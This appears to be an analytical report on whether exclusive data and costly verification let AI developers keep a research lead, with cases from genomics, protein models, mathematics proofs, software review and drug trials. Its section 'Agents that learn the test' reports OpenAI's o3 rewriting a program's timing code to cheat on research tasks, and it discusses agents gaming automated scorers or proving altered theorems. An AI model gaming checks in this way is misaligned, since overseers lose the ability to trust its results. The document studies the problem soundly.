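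The followers may have benefited indirectly from the leaders' data through distillation, but this could be getting harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defences have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%.

Usage seems to protect a developer's revenue better than its lead in capability. Closed models kept most of OpenRouter's business even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with 23 cents for open models. Nagle attributes this to customers building whole systems around one model, which makes switching expensive. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running models and attracts people who like to switch, so customers elsewhere may be even more loyal.

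A company that keeps a model private learns about it only from its own staff and agents. This is a handicap in most fields, but in AI research the staff are the specialists, and the company sees whether their ideas work when it trains a model.

### Celera and the human genome

Around 2000, two groups were sequencing the human genome, the complete set of human DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its sequences online for anyone to use, while Celera, a private company, sold access to its own. Academics could use Celera's data for research but couldn't pass them on, and companies that wanted to develop products had to negotiate a licence. In 2001 Celera had sequences for 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet covered. The public project had sequenced all of them by 2003, so Celera's exclusive control of those sequences lasted two years at most.

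In a 2013 study, the economist Heidi Williams used this episode to measure how private control affects later research. She compared Celera's genes with genes the public project sequenced over the same period. The two groups looked similar beforehand, so later differences were probably due to Celera's restrictions. For each gene, she counted the papers linking it to a human trait or disease and recorded whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. She also followed individual genes over time to see whether research increased once the restriction ended. Both methods suggested that Celera's control had reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

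The gap was still visible in 2009, six years after the last restriction had ended. One possible reason is that scientists build on earlier papers, and a gene that nobody studied in 2001 had no papers to build on in 2003. However, Williams measured research on particular genes, and scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on others instead. Total research may therefore have fallen by much less than 20 to 30%.

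Celera itself didn't gain a lasting lead. It turned from selling data to developing drugs in 2002, and in 2005 decided to release its sequences to the public. It had been selling data that a well-funded competitor was about to give away. A company with data that nobody else could collect would have done better, and outsiders' research might have suffered for longer. But the case suggests that even a short period of exclusivity can leave outsiders behind without making the owner a winner.

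### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

Google DeepMind and its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, described the method behind AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including many drugs. The companies at first withheld its code and weights, so scientists could use it only through a website that limited the number of predictions and banned commercial use.

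DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 largely on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists have deposited structures since 1971, so anyone with enough computing power and skill could try to rebuild the model.

| Date | Release | Time since AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | HelixFold3, from the Chinese company Baidu | Over 3 months |
| September 2024 | Chai-1, from the American startup Chai Discovery | 4 months |
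| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3's own code, with weights for academics on request | 6 months |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1, from researchers at MIT, free for commercial use | 6 months |

Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 succeeded on 77% of a standard set of protein–drug pairs, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The company ran this test itself, and the models imitating AlphaFold 3 didn't match it on every kind of molecule. Still, their developers took no longer than the academic team that had reproduced AlphaFold 2. When the data are public and the owner has published the method, withholding the model preserves a lead for only a few months.

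In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its internal drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult set of protein–drug pairs, chosen to be unlike those in the training data. It published scores but not the model or the method. Outsiders can run their own models on the same public test, but they can't try Isomorphic's system on new molecules or tell how much of the improvement came from proprietary data, a better method or more computing power. If open models take much longer than six months to match it, that would be consistent with a data advantage, but the unpublished method could explain the delay just as well.

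### The enzyme that two groups found

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said that Claude had found a system in viruses with a similar pattern of repeated DNA, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

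According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidates, then to 20. One agent found a row of short repeats beside one of the genes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, as Anthropic acknowledged. Anthropic claimed only to be the first to recognise the wider system, which includes the repeats and a second protein.

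According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic then looked for signs that the repeats do something by reanalysing another team's published data from a 2022 experiment. It found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, and its scientists got the same result after putting the repeats into bacteria. Nobody has yet shown what the system does, or that its enzyme is active.

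Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays The New York Times' account in Russian, Mestre said he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 experiment. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of papers about the enzymes to Claude.

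Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. He offers two explanations in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Information about his work may have reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists may have given the search more prior knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. He thinks the second is more plausible. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

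Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work.

Whichever account is right, keeping the finding unpublished gave its owners little protection, because the data behind it were public. By Anthropic's account, its agents took less than a day to pick out a pattern in sequences that the Copenhagen group had been studying for years. Under Mestre's preferred explanation, experts with many agents found the pattern because they knew where to look. Only his first explanation requires a leak of private data. A team at Stanford had also independently described a comparable but distinct system, as we would expect when many people can search the same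 databases.

The case is weaker evidence that a private system can dominate biology. A list of DNA repeats is a starting point, and the Copenhagen group may know things about the system that Anthropic doesn't. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an "interesting pattern" into useful knowledge.

### What the contracts allow

Outsiders who use an AI company's model have to trust its terms. Since August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) has given people on its consumer plans a choice about whether the company may train on their conversations. If they agree, the company keeps their data for up to five years. The change doesn't apply to Anthropic's services for businesses, governments and education, or to software that connects to Claude directly. Because the consumer terms permit some training on conversations,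 Anthropic's statement about Mestre's case may refer only to the model that ran the search. A scientist who uses a personal account at work may also have weaker protection than her university's contract would give her.

Businesses have been winning stricter terms on how AI companies handle their data. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would keep all customer data from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to look for cyberattacks, though it promised not to train on it. Customers objected. Anthropic admitted that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)" (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) described a replacement developed with more than 100 customers, with the first version due on 23 November. Customers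 store the records on their own cloud service and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for signs of an attack and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't read the records.

OpenAI already offers eligible customers a service that keeps no data. It is also testing a way to run its models without being able to see the prompts, even during processing.

Competition probably explains much of why customers have so far had the stronger position in bargaining over their data. A bank or drug company that dislikes one developer's terms can go to another whose model is nearly as good. If only one company had a model that could do the work, customers would have less power to refuse when it asked for their data. A large capability gap could therefore help a developer get the data that would make the gap last.

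Developers also have a reason not to take all the user data they could, since gaining one discovery this way could lose them the trust of thousands of laboratories. Mestre is winding down the projects he ran with Claude and moving to other models, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before entering unpublished results.

The conflict is sharper when the developer competes with its customers. R&D World reports that Anthropic plans to run a drug-discovery programme while selling Claude Science, a research tool, to drug companies. The programme will target neglected diseases that those companies wouldn't pursue, and Anthropic presented the programme partly as a way to gain credibility with them. The focus on neglected diseases avoids direct competition for now, but Anthropic has not said what it would do with a promising drug.

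### Drug companies pool their records

Drug companies hold decades of results on failed molecules, and they have found ways to learn from each other's data without sharing it. From 2019 to 2022, ten of them did this through federated learning in a European project called MELLODDY. Each company trained a shared model on its own computers and sent only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server. The server combined the changes and returned the improved model, so no company saw another's records. Together, the ten companies had more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules.

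All ten companies made better predictions than they had alone. Adding more data kept helping, but by less and less. The gains were markedly larger for predicting whether a drug is safe and how the body processes it than for predicting whether it hits its target. This suits the companies, because they lose little by helping each other avoid toxic molecules, whereas a rival that learns about a target might beat them to the drug.

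In 2025 a group including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began to use the same approach on protein structures. They are training OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, on structures from their own laboratories. That September, the drug company Eli Lilly began offering small biotechnology firms free use of models trained on data that it said had cost more than $1 billion to collect. In return, the firms contribute training data.

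These projects start from public methods or the drug companies' own models and add data that no AI developer has. A private research system may be much better at reasoning about molecules but still worse at predicting which ones damage the liver. Pooling could also create a different kind of private lead, because a university or small company outside the group may be unable to match the pooled data.

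### How long would it take to replace the data?

A lead from exclusive data lasts until a rival collects equivalent data or learns to do without it. Rivals can get published papers immediately, which is one reason to expect exclusive data to matter least in mathematics. Writing and testing scored tasks can take a rival weeks or months, and collecting usage records takes longer because the rival first needs customers. Several developers have enough of both kinds of data.

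The data that best protect a developer's lead are probably the results of its own AI research. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents learns every day which changes to a training method failed, and it has no reason to publish those results. A rival can get the same information only by using a similar amount of computing power or by hiring someone who remembers the results. Since these records also help the company improve its next model, they could strengthen the feedback loop. But they lose value as methods change, because a change that failed on last year's model may work on this year's. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much these records help.

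Data about the physical world can take much longer to replace. Adding more AI agents doesn't shorten a study that has to follow patients for ten years. Such data could sustain a lead for a decade, but hospitals, drug companies and manufacturers usually hold it, so an AI developer has to pay for access, form a partnership or run its own experiments. When several capable developers want the data, its owners can demand a large share of the gains. An exclusive contract between a leading developer and a major data owner would be more worrying, because rivals with an equally good model would still lack the data.

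## Who can afford to check what research agents produce?

Even a company with the best model, the most agents and exclusive data has to check which of its agents' answers are right. A computer can check some answers in minutes, but others take an expert several days or a hospital several years.

### Two costs that fall at different speeds

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of getting work done by machine is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it. In their model, the first cost for a given task is

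cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

H measures how complex the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is the firm's own data and know-how. The second cost is

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the price of an expert's time, t is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, and S is the expert's experience. Doubling the computing power halves the cost to automate but does not change the cost to verify. The delay t ranges from milliseconds for an error that a programming tool catches to years for a bad investment. Experience helps because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out, but experienced experts charge more. If one expert has twice the experience of another and charges three times as much, her checks cost 50% more.

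A firm hands a task to agents when that costs less than paying a person, and has the result checked only when the check costs less than a set budget. As computing gets cheaper, more and more tasks become cheap enough to hand to agents but remain too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use much of this unchecked work anyway, because each firm gains from working faster while others bear part of the harm.

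This argument is theoretical. Its two equations are assumptions about how costs behave, and they produce a widening gap because computing power appears in only one of them. Catalini and colleagues support the argument with other people's studies, such as one in which AI raised output per worker by 50% but made the work more similar. Those studies fit the model, but they don't measure how fast either cost is falling.

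The argument also depends partly on how Catalini and colleagues define verification. Once a computer can carry out a check, as when it runs a programmer's tests, they count it as execution instead. Verification is then whatever checking still needs a person, so more computing power can't make it cheaper. Their argument is strongest in fields where computers have taken over little of the checking, and it applies least to mathematics, where they can now do most of it.

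### How many results survive?

A simple formula shows why the cost of a check matters so much. Suppose that agents produce N candidate results, that a share s of them is correct, and that checkers have T hours and need h hours for each candidate. If the checks never go wrong and the checkers take candidates at random,

accepted results = s × min(N, T/h)

The second factor is the number of candidates produced or the number the budget can check, whichever is smaller. For example, a system might produce 10,000 candidates, of which 5% are correct, and the budget for checking them might be 1,000 hours.

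| Time per check | Candidates checked | Accepted | Accepted with twice as many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 hours (36 seconds) | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

If each check takes 10 hours, 1,000 hours is enough to check only 100 of the 10,000 candidates. The 9,900 left unchecked include 495 correct results, and doubling the number of agents only adds more unchecked candidates. Checking time stops being the limit when a check takes six minutes, because 1,000 hours is then just enough for all 10,000.

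If a better model raises the share of correct results from 5% to 10%, accepted results double whether a check takes 36 seconds or 10 hours. Slow checking therefore cancels the advantage of having more agents but not that of having a better model, which hurts outsiders who hope to make up for a weaker model by running more agents.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most striking example so far of a result that is cheap to check. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he found it with an internal version of Claude. By his account, summarised in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the work began in earnest on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November. He chose the direction, and near the end Claude was using mathematics he had not mastered. On 20 November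 he published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in all.

*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), from unwire.hk, reports that dozens of people rebuilt the files within a day and found no errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's main statement matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge and Claude had not proved an easier statement by mistake. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certificate. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the certificate as expressing "full confidence" in the result.

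Lean has had bugs, so the communities also used checkers that other people had written in other programming languages. A bug in one checker is unlikely to turn up in another. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The communities ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

Mathematicians elsewhere could repeat all this on university computers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, but he published the scripts so that anyone can rerun them. HeadTopics reports that Andrew Sutherland's independent checkers at MIT took about 28 minutes and about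 three minutes.

A proof written for people takes much longer to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil told colleagues about a proof of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it in late November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The comparison is a little unfair to human proofs because Masullo hadn't finished writing. He says the manuscript has problems and is far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

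#### What the certificate leaves out

Nobody can yet explain why the proof works. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true, so they wanted a proof more for new ideas than for the answer. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI tools, but so far it reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements and proves none of them outright.

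Alpöge didn't release a readable paper. He wrote in a note that the argument was more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. The real figure is about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Lean could not have caught the wrong page count, because it checks the theorem, not claims about it.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original 17 million. It had passed all of Rubinstein's checks by the next day. Even a short proof still doesn't explain anything if no person has read it, but people have a better chance of studying this version than the original.

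The prize will also be delayed, because the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers it, require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could have the money.

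#### Who pays for a cheap check?

Formal proofs are cheap to check because the expensive work is in writing them. Anthropic reports that a team of agents translated Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in a little under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens from an internal model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. At the $50 per million tokens implied by Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes work, that would cost $300,000, though this is only a rough guide because the price is for a different company's model. A large AI company can easily afford that to convince the world of a famous result, but few mathematics departments could.

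### Correct, new and worth reading

Even a correct proof may not be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, and Weil deleted his post. The search was useful, but the claim of discovery was wrong, and correcting it took someone who knew the problems well. The proof checker Lean would not have prevented the mistake, because it accepts old proofs as well as new ones.

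A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, The Next Web reported. That was far more than one person could look through. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. McBurnett downloaded every Lean proof and checked that each was internally consistent, though he says he didn't understand any of them. One outsider could therefore do for free what would once have taken a large team of referees, at least for the formal proofs. But he did not establish that each one proves what its manuscript claims.

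People have to read the other manuscripts. Suppose 300 of them have no formal proof and a referee needs 40 hours for each. Checking them would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one expert. Experts also have to decide which of the 722 results matter, which computers can't yet do. The mathematician Terence Tao argued in a lecture this summer, which McBurnett quotes, that his field should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", meaning explaining, refereeing and simplifying proofs.

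### Software that people no longer read

Programmers can test code automatically, but tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so companies also have colleagues review each other's changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how these reviews changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compares each developer's output before and after they began using AI.

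| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company met its goal after ten months, although He and colleagues attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to AI in their main estimate. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. These figures imply that the number of changes that received a written comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Each human reviewer carefully read about as many changes as before, and the rest went to AI reviewers or were approved without comment.

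The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, nor did the rate at which they followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that such measures miss slower damage, such as code that nobody can maintain. The developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain, and the company was an unusually favourable place to try it.

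Something similar is happening in AI research itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code collections from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Among changes that showed no trace of AI, about 80% were reviewed by someone other than the person who wrote them. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when each contributor is given equal weight. For "fleet operators", whose work shows heavy automation, the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't fully explain why this group's rate is so low.

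More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Releases may be held back by checking, by deciding what to build, or by a shortage of people who want another program. The totals can't separate these explanations, though the lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests that low demand is at least part of the reason.

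### When the authors grade the agents

Research papers are harder to check than code because nobody can write a test for whether a paper answers its question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The original authors, who were unusually good judges for this work, then graded each of the agent's papers as they would any other submission.

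Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways.

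Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and both companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues could have had an agent write hundreds of papers, at six days and a few thousand dollars each, but they could study only two because checking each one took days of work by an expert on its exact question.

Ordinary peer review is quicker, but much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A firm that submitted enough agent-written papers would get some accepted by luck.

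### Years in the clinic

In medicine, checking a result can take longer than producing it. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design a molecule that acts on that target. The company reached a drug candidate in about 18 months and announced it in February 2021. Results from the first trial to test whether the drug, now called rentosertib, might help patients appeared in June 2025, more than four years later.

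In the trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, and those on the placebo lost 20. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so doctors need larger and longer trials before they can rely on the result.

An infinitely fast AI system would have saved only the 18 months, about a quarter of the nearly six years from target to trial results. More agents could have proposed thousands of other molecules, but each would have had to wait for the same laboratories, regulators and volunteers. A better model could still help by proposing molecules that are less likely to fail, which raises the correct share in the formula.

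### Can AI do the checking?

If people are too slow, a firm can have AI models check each other's work. Catalini and colleagues think this gives false confidence, because the models are likely to have learned the same mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 candidates, of which 500 are correct, an AI checker that accepts every correct candidate and 5% of the wrong ones would accept 975, including 475 wrong ones. A second checker that errs independently at the same 5% rate would cut the 475 to about 24, but one that makes the same mistakes as the first would accept all 475 again.

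Lean avoids this problem because it is not an AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean applies fixed rules of logic. A language model works by statistics, so the two are unlikely to fail in the same way.

Where no such tool exists, the evidence on AI checkers is mixed. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts later raised. But they listed serious flaws among dozens of small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. With only two papers, both bad, we can't tell whether it recognised bad research or would have rejected anything.

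An automatic check can also mislead people about physical results. In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. The chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, with colleagues, reanalyzed its X-ray measurements and argued that it had made no new materials. The software that interpreted the measurements had often mistaken known compounds for new ones.

AI could still save experts a great deal of time by screening results before they check them. Suppose a screening model keeps all 500 correct candidates and discards 8,000 of the 9,500 wrong ones. A quarter of the remaining 2,000 are correct, so experts with time for 100 checks accept 25 results instead of five. A firm whose private model is better at both research and screening would have more correct candidates to check and would spend fewer checks on wrong ones.

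#### Agents that learn the test

Screening works only if agents can't game it, and training them on automatic scores can reward them for doing so. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. Asked to speed up a program in one task, it rewrote the code that timed the program. Newer models may cheat less, or in ways that are harder to detect.

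When experts can check only a few candidates, a small amount of cheating can keep them from finding any good ones. If an automatic scorer ranks the 10,000 candidates and experts check the top 100, then 100 candidates that got perfect scores by cheating would use up all 1,000 hours, and the experts would accept nothing.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for cheating and found no significant case. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, but both gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers and cited its approval in their final reports. Formal proofs can also mislead, because an agent could prove a subtly different theorem or slip in an extra assumption. This is why the people who checked the Riemann proof spent so much effort on the statement and the axioms. They had only a handful of theorems to check, whereas a firm that scores thousands of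 experiments would have to guard every scorer against cheating.

### Who gains when checks are cheap, and when they are not?

A firm can use a formal proof to show that it has a result without giving anyone access to the system that found it. Buyers usually can't judge an idea without seeing it, but anyone can confirm a theorem from a proof file while learning very little from it. Rivals know that Anthropic's internal model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof's 17 million unreadable lines give them little help in finding the next one.

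Outsiders also check the firm's results for free, at least for famous problems. Volunteers and university mathematicians certified Alpöge's proof in a day. For lesser results, the firm may have to use its own staff. When an unreleased Claude model found an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, two Anthropic mathematicians studied the argument while another employee worked with Claude on the Lean version.

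However, a certificate is weak evidence about the private system because it doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much the computing cost, or how much of the work was Alpöge's. Outsiders can therefore be sure the theorem is correct without knowing how far ahead Anthropic is.

Easy checking also helps outsiders, and in one respect it helps them more. Mathematicians have long ignored most amateur proofs of famous conjectures because reading them takes too much time. A Lean proof by an unknown student with a public model is as easy to check as one by Anthropic, so the student no longer needs a reputation to be taken seriously. Easy checking also lets outsiders make up for a lower success rate by producing more candidates. In the next illustration, a firm produces 10,000 candidates of which 10% are correct, and outsiders produce 100,000 of which 5% are correct.

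| Time per check | Hours available | Firm's accepted results | Outsiders' accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 hours | 1,000 each | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 hours | 1,000 each | 10 | 5 |
| 10 hours | Firm 1,000, outsiders 5,000 | 10 | 25 |

When candidates are quick to check, outsiders win on problems that public models can solve, because they have more agents. When checking is slow, the outcome depends on who can spend more hours on it and whose candidates are better, and the outsiders' 90,000 extra candidates make no difference.

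When checking is expensive, it favours whoever has the laboratories, the patients' trust and the experts' time, and in most fields that is not the AI developer. A drug company with a public model and a good clinical department may bring more drugs to patients than an AI company with a much better model but no clinical department.

Experts may also become scarcer. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to judge work by doing a lot of it, and that firms are automating the junior jobs in which they learn. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. If they are right, organisations that already employ experienced people will gain, and university groups that depend on training their own may suffer. The fall in employment doesn't yet show a shortage of people who can check agents' work, since today's 24-year-olds would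 not be senior experts for many years.

The high cost of checking ideas helps AI developers most in AI research, because they own the chips that the experiments need. An outsider with an equally good idea for a training method may be unable to test it at the scale that matters.
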